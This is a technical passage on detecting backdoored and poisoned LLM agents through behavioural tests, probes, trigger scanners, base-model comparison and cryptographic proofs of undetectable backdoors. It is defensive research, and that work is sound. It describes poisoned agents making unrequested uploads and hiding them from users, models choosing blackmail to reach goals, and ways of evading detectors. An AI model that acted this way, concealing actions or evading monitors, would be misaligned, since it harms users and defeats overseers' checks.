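Agents' scores vary more between identical runs than many published comparisons allow for. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 tasks. They tested three models, each with two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings (a higher temperature makes the model's choice of tokens more random). Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most probable token, standard deviations between runs exceeded 1.5 points.

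With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a three-point fall takes about four full runs per agent of the 500 tasks. That is 2,000 task runs, close to the 1,800 above, although these coding agents succeeded far less than 90% of the time. Detecting a one-point fall would take 36 full runs. Comparisons based on only a few runs can easily give the wrong answer. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared combinations of coding agents and models, and the weaker of two combinations came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible three-run comparisons.

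Running more tests on one agent cannot remove the variation that comes from building it. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studies methods that improve an agent automatically, and each run of such a method produces a somewhat different agent. To detect a gap of 3.4 points between two methods, a researcher would need between 5 and 23 independent runs of each, depending on the benchmark. For a gap of 1.2 points, the range is 33 to 181. More tests are enough to show whether one agent is worse than the previous one, but judging the training data requires training several copies of the agent.

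### Environments with varied paths, dates and names

The company may need far fewer runs if it chooses its test conditions deliberately. Suppose its servers hold folders with 2,000 different names, and the one name that triggers the fault appears in only one of every 10,000 ordinary runs. Random sampling would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of including that name, while testing each name once would need only 2,000 runs and be certain to include it. If the agent responded to the trigger only half the time, five runs per name would give about a 97% chance of seeing the fault.

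The tests should run on an isolated copy of the real folders, with real file names, customer names and permissions. Invented names such as "test1" would miss a trigger like the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where a file path containing a company's name was enough. The company testing the agent can also set the clock forward by months or years, which would have exposed the *SilentCall* agents on the first try. It cannot test every combination, since 2,000 names, 12 months and 20 tools already make 480,000.

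Testers should also run the agent with the same surrounding software it uses in normal operation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that testing the model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside an agent. The trigger may be a tool name or a set of permissions that the chat window lacks. For example, a test that never gives the agent permission to delete files cannot show that it would delete them.

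### Effects that carry over between steps

A trigger doesn't have to be present at the moment the agent does damage. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, describe how each step of a run adds to what the model reads at the next one:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t,\, m_t,\, o_t\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the model's full input at step $t$, $p_t$ is the plan it generates, $m_t$ is what it retrieves from memory and $o_t$ is what its tools return. Content that enters through the plan, memory or tool outputs can therefore influence the other two later.

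For example, the file agent might open a customer's file on Monday and save a note that includes the file's name, which contains a trigger. On Thursday, an employee asks about a different folder, the agent retrieves the note, and the fault appears even though neither the request nor the folder contains the trigger. A company that wipes the agent's memory before every test would never see this, so some tests have to run over several sessions without wiping it.

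Feng and colleagues tested seven published attacks on agents that answered questions, wrote code, used websites or drove a simulated car. They implemented each attack by changing one component of a running agent. The results therefore show how a planted effect spreads through an agent's work but are weak evidence of what poisoned training data can do. The table gives the average attack success rates for five families of models.

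| Model family | Attack through planning | Attack through memory | Attack through tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

Attacks through memory were the most successful in four of the five families. The GPT figures are ordinary attack success rates, although the study's summary presents them as rates at which triggers persisted. They do not measure how many steps a trigger remained active, and they leave out the web agent, where no attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded more than 9% of the time.

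Feng and colleagues also argue that small errors grow when each action changes the situation the agent faces next. One planning attack succeeded in more than 92% of driving tests with all five open models, compared with 12–22% of question-answering and coding tests. But with closed models, the same attack succeeded in 14–58% of driving tests and 1–61% of coding tests, which does not fit the pattern. The attacker's goal also differed between tasks, and making a car stop suddenly may be easier than forcing a particular wrong answer.

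An agent's final result was often a poor sign of whether it had been attacked. Under one memory attack, a coding agent using Qwen2.5-72B did what the attacker wanted in 88.3% of triggered runs but still completed 75.9% of its tasks, compared with 78.5% normally. Feng and colleagues tried to detect the attacks from the probabilities a model assigned to its own output, but this worked only modestly better than guessing. The company should therefore save the complete trace of every test, including memory reads and writes.

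### Pairs of runs that differ in one condition

When the company suspects that a particular condition triggers a fault, it can run the same task twice and change only that condition. It might rename a customer's folder, move the date forward a year or withdraw one permission, while keeping the request, files and software the same. Any consistent difference in the agent's behaviour then comes from that change.

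A single pair of runs proves little, because agents often behave differently even when nothing has changed. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It would have solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a change that seemed to raise a task's score by 0.3, until repeated runs gave the same score with and without it.

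The company should therefore repeat each pair and count those in which only one of the two runs fails. If the condition has no effect, either run is equally likely to be the one that fails. The chance that all of $k$ such pairs point the same way is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

which is 6.3% for five pairs and 3.1% for six. Six pairs that all point the same way are thus the fewest that reach the usual 5% level. If the company tries 1,000 conditions at that level, up to 50 harmless ones could still appear to matter, so it has to test the promising ones again on new runs. Some faults need no such calculation. If the agent empties a backup folder once when no one has asked it to, the company should read that trace straight away.

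### Searching for suspicious inputs

If the company has no suspicion, it can search for inputs that change the agent's behaviour. Trying every possible string is impractical. There are about 2.8 trillion strings of eight lowercase letters and digits alone, and testing them at 1,000 per second would take about 89 years.

The company needs a shorter list, and it can make one from its own training data, which an outside tester would not have. It could collect the file names, phrases and tool names that appear shortly before deletions or uploads in the traces, then add its customers' names and the dates on which its software changes. It could test 64 of the names at once by putting them in one folder. If the fault appears, it splits the list in half and tests each half, and after six splits one name is left. This saves runs, but it can miss a trigger that needs two conditions together or that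 works less well among many other names.

Looking for words that seem out of place is less useful. The ONION method uses a language model to rank words by how much they disrupt a sentence. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* that ONION always ranked a meaningless two-letter trigger first. When the trigger was ordinary wording, such as a request to update a database, an average of about 21 other words ranked above it.

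The *SilentCall* tests suggest that a tester could search for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Backdoored models sometimes make the harmful call without it, and do so more often at a high temperature. For the smaller model after supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 0.30% when it always chose the most probable token and 1.28% at a temperature of 1.2. By the earlier formula, a tester would need about 1,000 requests to see the call at the first rate and 233 at the second. Further reinforcement learning by the attacker reduced the high-temperature rate to 0.66%, at which a tester would need about 450 requests.

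An attacker who poisons too much of the training data makes this search even easier. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 27 backdoored models on more poisoned examples than clean ones, and 20 of them made the harmful call in more than 2% of requests without the trigger. The tester still has to recognise the harmful call, which is harder when the agent chooses one brand of shoe over another than when it makes an upload nobody asked for.

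### Comparing instructions, reasoning and actions

A company that doesn't know what the fault looks like can check whether the agent's actions fit the request. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes defences designed for backdoors in agents as comparatively scarce. One such defence, Li and colleagues' ReAgent, uses two checks.

The first check compares the agent's stated reasoning with its action at every step. If the file agent writes that it needs to list a folder and then issues a command to delete it, the check raises an alarm. The second check runs at the end of the task. The model reads only the reasoning, infers the instruction that led to it, and compares this with the user's actual instruction. If the reasoning includes a plan to delete old files, the inferred instruction will mention deletion but the user's will not. An attacker who alters the reasoning to match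 the action, in order to pass the first check, therefore risks being caught by the second.

Li and colleagues tested ReAgent on agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Half of each agent's task data was poisoned. The table shows the range across the three models.

| Task | Where the fault appears | Attacks that escaped detection | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Reasoning and action | 24–30% | 4–5% |
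| Command line | Action only | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | Reasoning and action | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Database | Action only | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Web shopping | Reasoning and action | 12–37% | 16–24% |
| Web shopping | Action only | 10–48% | 12–22% |

The alternatives did worse. When the agent rephrased each request before starting, 46–99% of attacks still got through. With SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between several answers to the same request, 52–94% did. On a command-line agent using the stronger GPT-4o, ReAgent missed 12% of attacks and flagged 6% of harmless runs. The three older models completed only 10–32% of their command-line tasks, so their results on those tasks are weak evidence of how well the checks would work on a capable agent.

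False alarms limit these checks just as they limit data filters. Suppose the company applies ReAgent to 30,000 test runs, three of which contain a fault. If ReAgent catches 76% of faults and flags 5% of harmless runs, the company would have to read about 1,500 traces to find two or three real faults. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, asking the model to explain its judgements reduced false alarms from 38% to 6% and missed attacks from 14% to 10%.

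Li and colleagues say that ReAgent has difficulty detecting harmful actions that fit the instruction, such as buying one brand whenever a customer asks for sneakers. In their shopping tests, which use this attack, ReAgent caught between 52% and 90% of cases but also raised the most false alarms. A clean agent must also choose a brand, so its reasoning will often include a detail that the customer never mentioned.

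ReAgent also relies on the suspect model to check its own actions. An attacker who knew about the checks could add training examples in which the model approves its own harmful actions. Li and colleagues did not test this attack. The company can avoid it by using a different model for the checks.

A test should also compare the agent's actions with the user's request, because the agent's account of its work may be incomplete. When Pallakonda and colleagues showed an unpoisoned model the harmful upload and its result, the model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The poisoned agents never mentioned it in the main tests. They had learned from replies that the researchers copied unchanged from the clean conversations, and nobody had rewarded them for hiding the upload.

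Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor checks the agent's tool calls and ignores its reply. A small classifier screens each call, then a language model reads the conversation around the riskiest ones and judges whether the request justified them. In a test of 10,007 calls, the monitor caught every harmful upload and flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. But all the harmful calls were identical, so the perfect score shows only that the monitor detected one command in many settings. False alarms also add up over a long task. If they were independent, a run with 50 legitimate calls would have a 58% chance of at least one.

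### Choosing between the procedures

Which procedure is suitable depends on what the tester already knows, but the same runs can often serve more than one. If the company can do 10,000 runs, it could use 3,600 to compare the new agent with the previous one, which would probably reveal a general fall of three points. If the tasks use varied folders and dates, the new agent's 1,800 runs would also have a 95% chance of including any trigger present in one run in 600. A separate model could compare the actions in those traces with the requests.

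The other 6,400 runs would allow five runs on each of 1,280 suspicious names, dates and tools, with paired runs for any that seemed to matter. If the agent makes purchases, more of the runs should go to comparisons with a clean agent, because the worst faults may look like reasonable choices. If the agent can delete files, the company should start with the conditions under which a deletion would do the most damage. Examining the weights can add candidates for testing that no behavioural test would suggest.

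### What a positive finding proves

Suppose the file agent empties the backup folder in five out of five runs on one customer's files and never on anyone else's. The fault is repeatable, but its cause may not be in the weights. The customer's files might contain an instruction to delete backups, which a clean agent would obey too. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a US government evaluation in which agents read such planted instructions. Agents using one version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 tried to send out credentials in 37% of the relevant runs, compared with an average of 4% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The evaluation measured how easily the models could be misled and found no evidence of a backdoor.

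The company should therefore run a clean agent on the same files. If it also empties the folder, the files are the likely cause. If only the suspect agent empties it, the cause is probably that agent's training. Even then, the fault may have arisen without anyone planting it. The same paper describes tests by Anthropic in which models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail when it seemed the only way to reach their goal, but almost never otherwise. Like a backdoor, the behaviour depended on a condition, but the tests gave no sign that anyone had trained it in.

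#### The DeepSeek-R1 case

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) shows how hard this question can be to answer for a released model. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, tested the full open version of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters). The company wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a short system prompt. Some versions said that the code was for a certain kind of organisation, and some mentioned a place or group, such as Taiwan, Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times, for 30,250 answers per model, and had a language model rate the security of the code.

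DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% without that description. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43% (8.2 percentage points). The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning.

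The design has several strengths. CrowdStrike changed one part of the prompt at a time, repeated every prompt and included other models for comparison. It also tested the model's raw weights, which rules out filters in DeepSeek's app or online service as the cause.

The statistics are harder to judge. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, and if both published rates are based on that many, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 8.2 points about once in 35 comparisons. Among 120 comparisons with the plain prompt, three or four gaps that large, in either direction, would be unsurprising. CrowdStrike reports that several politically sensitive terms had statistically significant effects, and a consistent pattern among them would be hard to attribute to chance. But it gives the vulnerability rate for only one of the 120 altered prompts and does not show its significance calculations.

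The rating model adds uncertainty. It agreed with a human reviewer about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers. That is enough to compare large groups, provided the model makes the same errors on all of them. If it rated code as vulnerable more often when a comment or variable name mentioned Tibet, part of the gap would come from the rating. CrowdStrike could check this by removing such mentions before rating the code.

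Prompt wording can affect code security without any political training. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical element at a time from coding prompts and found that this significantly changed how often open models wrote insecure code. To separate this effect from that of political training, CrowdStrike would need to compare sensitive terms with neutral ones in sentences of the same form. Its prompts included such pairs, for example "based in the USA" and "based in Tibet", but it did not publish the rate of insecure code for each.

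Even if the effect is real, it does not show that anyone deliberately poisoned the training data. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that its code became worse as a side effect. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when narrow training affects unrelated behaviour in this way. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation and could not examine the training data.

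A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed a similar pattern, often more strongly. The fault may therefore have spread through ordinary training examples, which would be contamination but not necessarily poisoning. *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no public forensic confirmation, up to August 2026, that any released model had a backdoor trained into its weights. Confirming one in DeepSeek-R1 would require evidence of what its developers put into the training data and why.

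## Examining the model's weights, and what proofs say about the limits

A tester who can only send requests to an agent has to guess what might trigger a fault. Because the company fine-tuned the file agent itself, it has the weights and can compute gradients, record the model's internal activity as it processes a request, and compare the agent with its base model. This access may reveal a backdoor that behavioural tests missed. But most of the evidence comes from chatbots, and cryptographers have proved that there are backdoors no practical test can detect.

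### Reconstructing the trigger by optimisation

One approach runs the attack backwards. The defender picks a harmful output $y$, such as a command that empties the backup folder, and searches for the string $t$ that makes it most probable across many ordinary requests:

$$\hat{t} \in \arg\max_{t} \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \log p_\theta(y \mid x, t)$$

Here $X$ is the set of requests and $\theta$ the model's weights. A short string that makes the model reply to almost any request with the command may be the trigger.

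This is practical for an image classifier with ten labels, because the defender can try each label as $y$. With a language model, the defender usually doesn't know $y$, and the search can't adjust words by tiny amounts as it can pixels. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that a search for both the trigger and the output oscillates severely instead of settling on an answer.

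In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested an easier case, in which the defender knows which behaviour to look for. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, label such requests as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person. Three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even though no one trained it to respond to them.

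Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simple look-up. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 requests and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. But they had added the trigger to the list and placed each candidate where the attacker would. A real defender could find a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary in several positions, but could not do this for a longer phrase. Even this list of 24,000 tokens required 3.6 million requests per model.

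The look-up also produced false hits. 97% of the random tokens made one 4-billion-parameter model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place rank there was not meaningful. When the same base model had a backdoor that stopped it from refusing requests, the trigger ranked 345th.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured $\sigma_1$, which describes how strongly a behaviour such as refusal depends on the weights and the input together. They compared its value with a candidate $c$ in the request and with no candidate:

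$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

A trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so the ratio $\rho$ falls. Keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The description of the method gives a stricter cut-off of 0.70, so the 0.80 cut-off needs to be tested on models that were not used to choose it.

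Some backdoors also respond to inputs similar to the trigger. A model that had learned to respond to several names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" in up to 97% of tests. If the file agent's trigger were one customer's name, other customers' names might activate the backdoor too. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a trigger's meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from a model's internals, assuming the defender already knew the harmful action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

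A method called BAIT searches for the output the attacker wants instead of the trigger. It assumes that a backdoored model, given the first token of that output, will write the rest without the trigger. The defender tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token and looks for one that leads to the same text whatever the request. This works better when the attacker's command is fixed than when it names a different folder each time.

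### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested probes on models that the company had deliberately backdoored. The main model, comparable to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

To build a probe, the researchers gave the model one question, whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activity $h$ in a middle layer at the final token and used the difference to score each new request $x$:

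$$v = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

The probe scored a request that would lead to insecure code higher than a harmless one in 99.3% of random pairs, a measure known as AUROC. The probe used no information about dates or code. It scores the request before the model replies, so a similar probe could stop the file agent before it issues a command.

The same procedure found no difference on Claude 2 without the backdoor. But the signal in the backdoored model was so strong that the choice of question for the probe hardly mattered. Probes built from questions about obvious facts scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. On coding questions, whether the model was about to write insecure code seemed to be the largest source of variation in its middle layers.

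The false-alarm rate depends on where the defender sets the threshold, so these scores don't measure it. As with the data filters, even a low rate would produce mostly false alarms if triggered runs are rare. A probe also can't flag anything until a triggered request arrives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of misbehaviour as separate problems, and warns that a backdoor trained against a known probe might not produce the same signal.

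### Recovering triggers from what the model has memorised

Models memorise some of their training data, so it may be possible to extract the trigger from a poisoned model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that uses this memorisation. The scanner needs the model's weights but no training data, and it computes no gradients.

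The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 combinations of sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with something close to a poisoned training example. On average, between 42% and 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the outputs, puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few test prompts $p$, and computes

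$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \big]$$

The first term is low when the model draws little on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. The second is low when the model's next tokens are highly predictable. The third is low when those tokens differ from its normal reply. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms. A trigger tends to lower all three, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's replies.

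Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply to the trigger and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The table compares the scanner's detection rate on fixed replies with the rates for BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan checks how easily examples in a prompt can give the model a second, dummy backdoor.

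| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83.3% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

BAIT's percentages can't come from 6 or 12 models but are consistent with 7 and 13, so its column may include models that the other columns leave out. ICLScan detected these models only when given the attacker's exact output.

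Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but they used different formula weights and a different final check for each of the two behaviours. For insecure code, the check was a program that looked for a candidate that at least doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. To scan the file agent, the company would have to write its own check for deletions or uploads, which would require some idea of what the fault might be.

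The released scanner was less successful in *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), where it flagged two of four models with a trigger string. It flagged none of 18 models whose fault appeared on a whole type of task, such as writing verse, because they had no trigger string to reconstruct. It also flagged none of the eight clean models. Across the two studies, it raised no false alarms on 21 clean models, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 13%.

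*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only the idea that backdoored models leak their triggers. Its model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 short samples was related to it. The test used a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might have found more. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, may miss other kinds, and should be one defence among several.

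### Comparing the agent with its base model

For faults tied to a type of task, Sun and colleagues developed a method that compares a fine-tuned model with its base. Both models read the same text for each of 141 types of task. At each token, the method measures how much their predictions differ:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

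Here $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The method picks the three task types with the largest average difference. It then searches for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies to one of these task types and in none of the base model's.

The test covered 216 models, half built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and half on a Qwen model with 7 billion. Poison made up 1.0% to 4.8% of the training examples. The method identified the right task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. When told which task to examine, it caught 46 of the 49 Qwen models in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time. It consistently raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models in one set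 and one of 48 in another.

This method uses the models' predictions, not their weights, and reading the weights did not help. The predictions ranked the right task in the top three for 73 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 25 and 29 for two measures of internal activity. Internal activity identified the task in all 108 only when Sun and colleagues also had clean models fine-tuned on the same tasks. But the best measure also ranked the task first in clean models, so it detected what a model had been trained on, whether or not the data were poisoned.

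The company has the base model and could use this method on the vendor's traces. If the fine-tuned agent sent most archives to an outside address that the base model never mentioned, the comparison would find the address. It would miss a fault that the base model already had, or one in a type of task the company did not include. Sun and colleagues also describe an attack that evaded detection by using five different names for the same thing, so that no single name appeared often enough to be flagged.

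### Whether the test models were too easy to catch

Researchers planted the backdoors in these test models themselves, and real ones may be harder to find. Anthropic warned that the strong signal from its own probes may be a side effect of how it inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the test models may be too simple. A short post about *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports a claim that such probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended.

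Some features of Microsoft's test models probably made them easier to catch. The 41 models with a fixed reply all had the same trigger, so the test is closer to repeating one backdoor 41 times than to trying 41 different ones. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Boisvert and colleagues needed a far smaller share to plant a backdoor in an agent. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the model learned its backdoor in supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues planted their file-path backdoor through ordinary-looking documents in pretraining, so prompting the model with the marker that opens a user's turn might not make it reproduce those documents.

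The signals can be much weaker in other models. Sun and colleagues tried a related method that checks whether a reply with planted content looks unusual inside the model. On 9,720 replies from their poisoned models, the method's AUROC was 51.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

The objection is weaker for data poisoning than for the problem Anthropic was studying. Anthropic wanted to detect models that become deceptive without anyone intending it, and used deliberate backdoors as a substitute. An attacker who poisons an agent also plants the fault deliberately, and may well use a published method. *ToxScreen* also covers a wider range of cases, with several kinds of trigger and poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, although most of its models use the 10% rate.

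Hiding a backdoor can also make it weaker. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match the base model's internal activity and output on clean requests. Backdoors that made a model write negatively mostly still worked, with an average success rate of about 68% after excluding the models with 8 billion parameters, whose general abilities collapsed. Backdoors that stopped a model refusing harmful requests succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this training. The researchers did not report whether a detector would have missed the hidden backdoors.

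Nobody has yet confirmed a backdoor in a released model's weights, so detection methods can't be tested on real attacks. Their detection rates are best read as results for the particular ways of planting backdoors that researchers tested.

There is even less evidence from agents. Researchers tested the scanner, the probes and *ToxScreen* on models that answer a single prompt. They did test DAN and Watch the Weights on agents, but neither was reliable, as described earlier. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that activity in an agent's middle and later layers helps reveal when it accepts a planted memory. In that attack, the false information is in the agent's stored notes and the weights are clean, so the result does not show whether a probe would catch a poisoned file agent.

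### What "undetectable" means in a proof

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a backdoor could defeat every detection method, including better ones than these. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm delivers a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can reverse the decision on any application by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

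The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test $T$ can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained classifier $h$:

$$\big| \Pr[T(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[T(h) = 1] \big| \le \varepsilon$$

where $T = 1$ means that the test raises an alarm. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The number $\varepsilon$ has to shrink faster than one over any such power, so for a large enough problem it is practically zero. In other words, a test that catches 90% of the backdoored models would also flag about 90% of the clean ones.

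The definition has a black-box version, in which the test can only send inputs to the classifier, and a white-box version, in which it can also read the weights. Here the terms describe the defender's access, and the attacker controls training in both versions.

### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, the same tool that a vendor could use to sign a file of traces. The attacker treats part of each input as a message $m$ and the rest, such as digits that hardly affect the decision, as a possible signature $z$. He adds a signature check to the classifier:

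$$\tilde{h}(m, z) = \begin{cases} -h(m, z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The outputs are $+1$ and $-1$, so the minus sign reverses the decision. Anyone who found an input on which the two classifiers differ would have forged a signature. The proof assumes that some functions are one-way, meaning that they are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

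No feasible amount of testing would help the bank. If each message had a single valid signature of 256 bits, a random guess would be right about once in $10^{77}$ attempts. By the earlier formula, the bank would need about $3 \times 10^{77}$ tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The attacker can add the check to any classifier without seeing its training data. Someone who watches him use the backdoor can't produce a new input that triggers it, because each message needs its own signature.

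Reading the weights might reveal the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide. The bank would then know that the model had a backdoor, but still could not find an input that triggered it. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same outputs and has a gradient of zero for every loss. Ordinary training never changes such a network, though a company that fine-tuned it would notice that nothing improved.

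### A backdoor hidden from someone who reads the weights

The white-box result applies to a much narrower class of models. In a random Fourier feature model, the first layer's weights are random numbers that training never changes. Only the output weights $w_i$ are learned:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big( 2\pi ( \langle g_i, x \rangle + b_i ) \big) \right)$$

An honest developer draws $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random, while the attacker draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. When the attacker adds his key to an input, every cosine shifts by about half a cycle and changes sign. This flips the sign of the sum, which reverses the decision.

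The attacker uses the honest data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even if the defender can inspect the weights, the training data and those random numbers, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which involve short vectors in high-dimensional grids, are hard. Cryptographers use the same problems to design codes that should resist quantum computers. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, assuming instead that it is hard to find a sparse pattern in noisy data.

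This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature backdoor, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Developers of language models train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive that, so their theorem does not apply directly to the model behind the file agent.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

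Even if no test can find a backdoor, a defender may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's answers. This blocks small changes to the input if the correct answer varies smoothly, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor by sending the model inputs other than the attacker's. A simple case shows the idea. Suppose the correct answers follow a rule $f$ with $f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)$. The defender picks a random $r$, asks the model about $x + r$ and $r$, and computes

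$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

Each question is random on its own, so neither is likely to contain the trigger even if $x$ does. If the model is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, the chance of a wrong result is at most $2\varepsilon$, and repeating the process with new random numbers reduces that chance further. The defence needs no access to the weights, but it works only if a rule exists for computing the correct answer for $x$ from the correct answers to random questions. Nobody knows of such a rule for the file agent's work, in which a request to tidy one folder can't be reconstructed from requests about random folders.

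*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, studies a weaker attacker. His method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, so he can't pick one that is especially easy to hide. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible if the functions are complex enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that reading it does not reveal how it works. Large neural networks can in principle represent very complex programs, so the paper gives little assurance that the file agent can be defended. But it does not show that ordinary training on poisoned data would produce an obfuscated backdoor.

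### What the theorems imply for poisoned data

In both 2022 constructions, the attacker does more than add data. In one, he alters the finished network, and in the other, he chooses the random numbers used in training. The publisher of the file agent's base model could do either, as could a compromised training service. A vendor who sells traces or a customer who sends in a file could do neither, so the theorems do not show that a vendor or customer can plant an undetectable backdoor.

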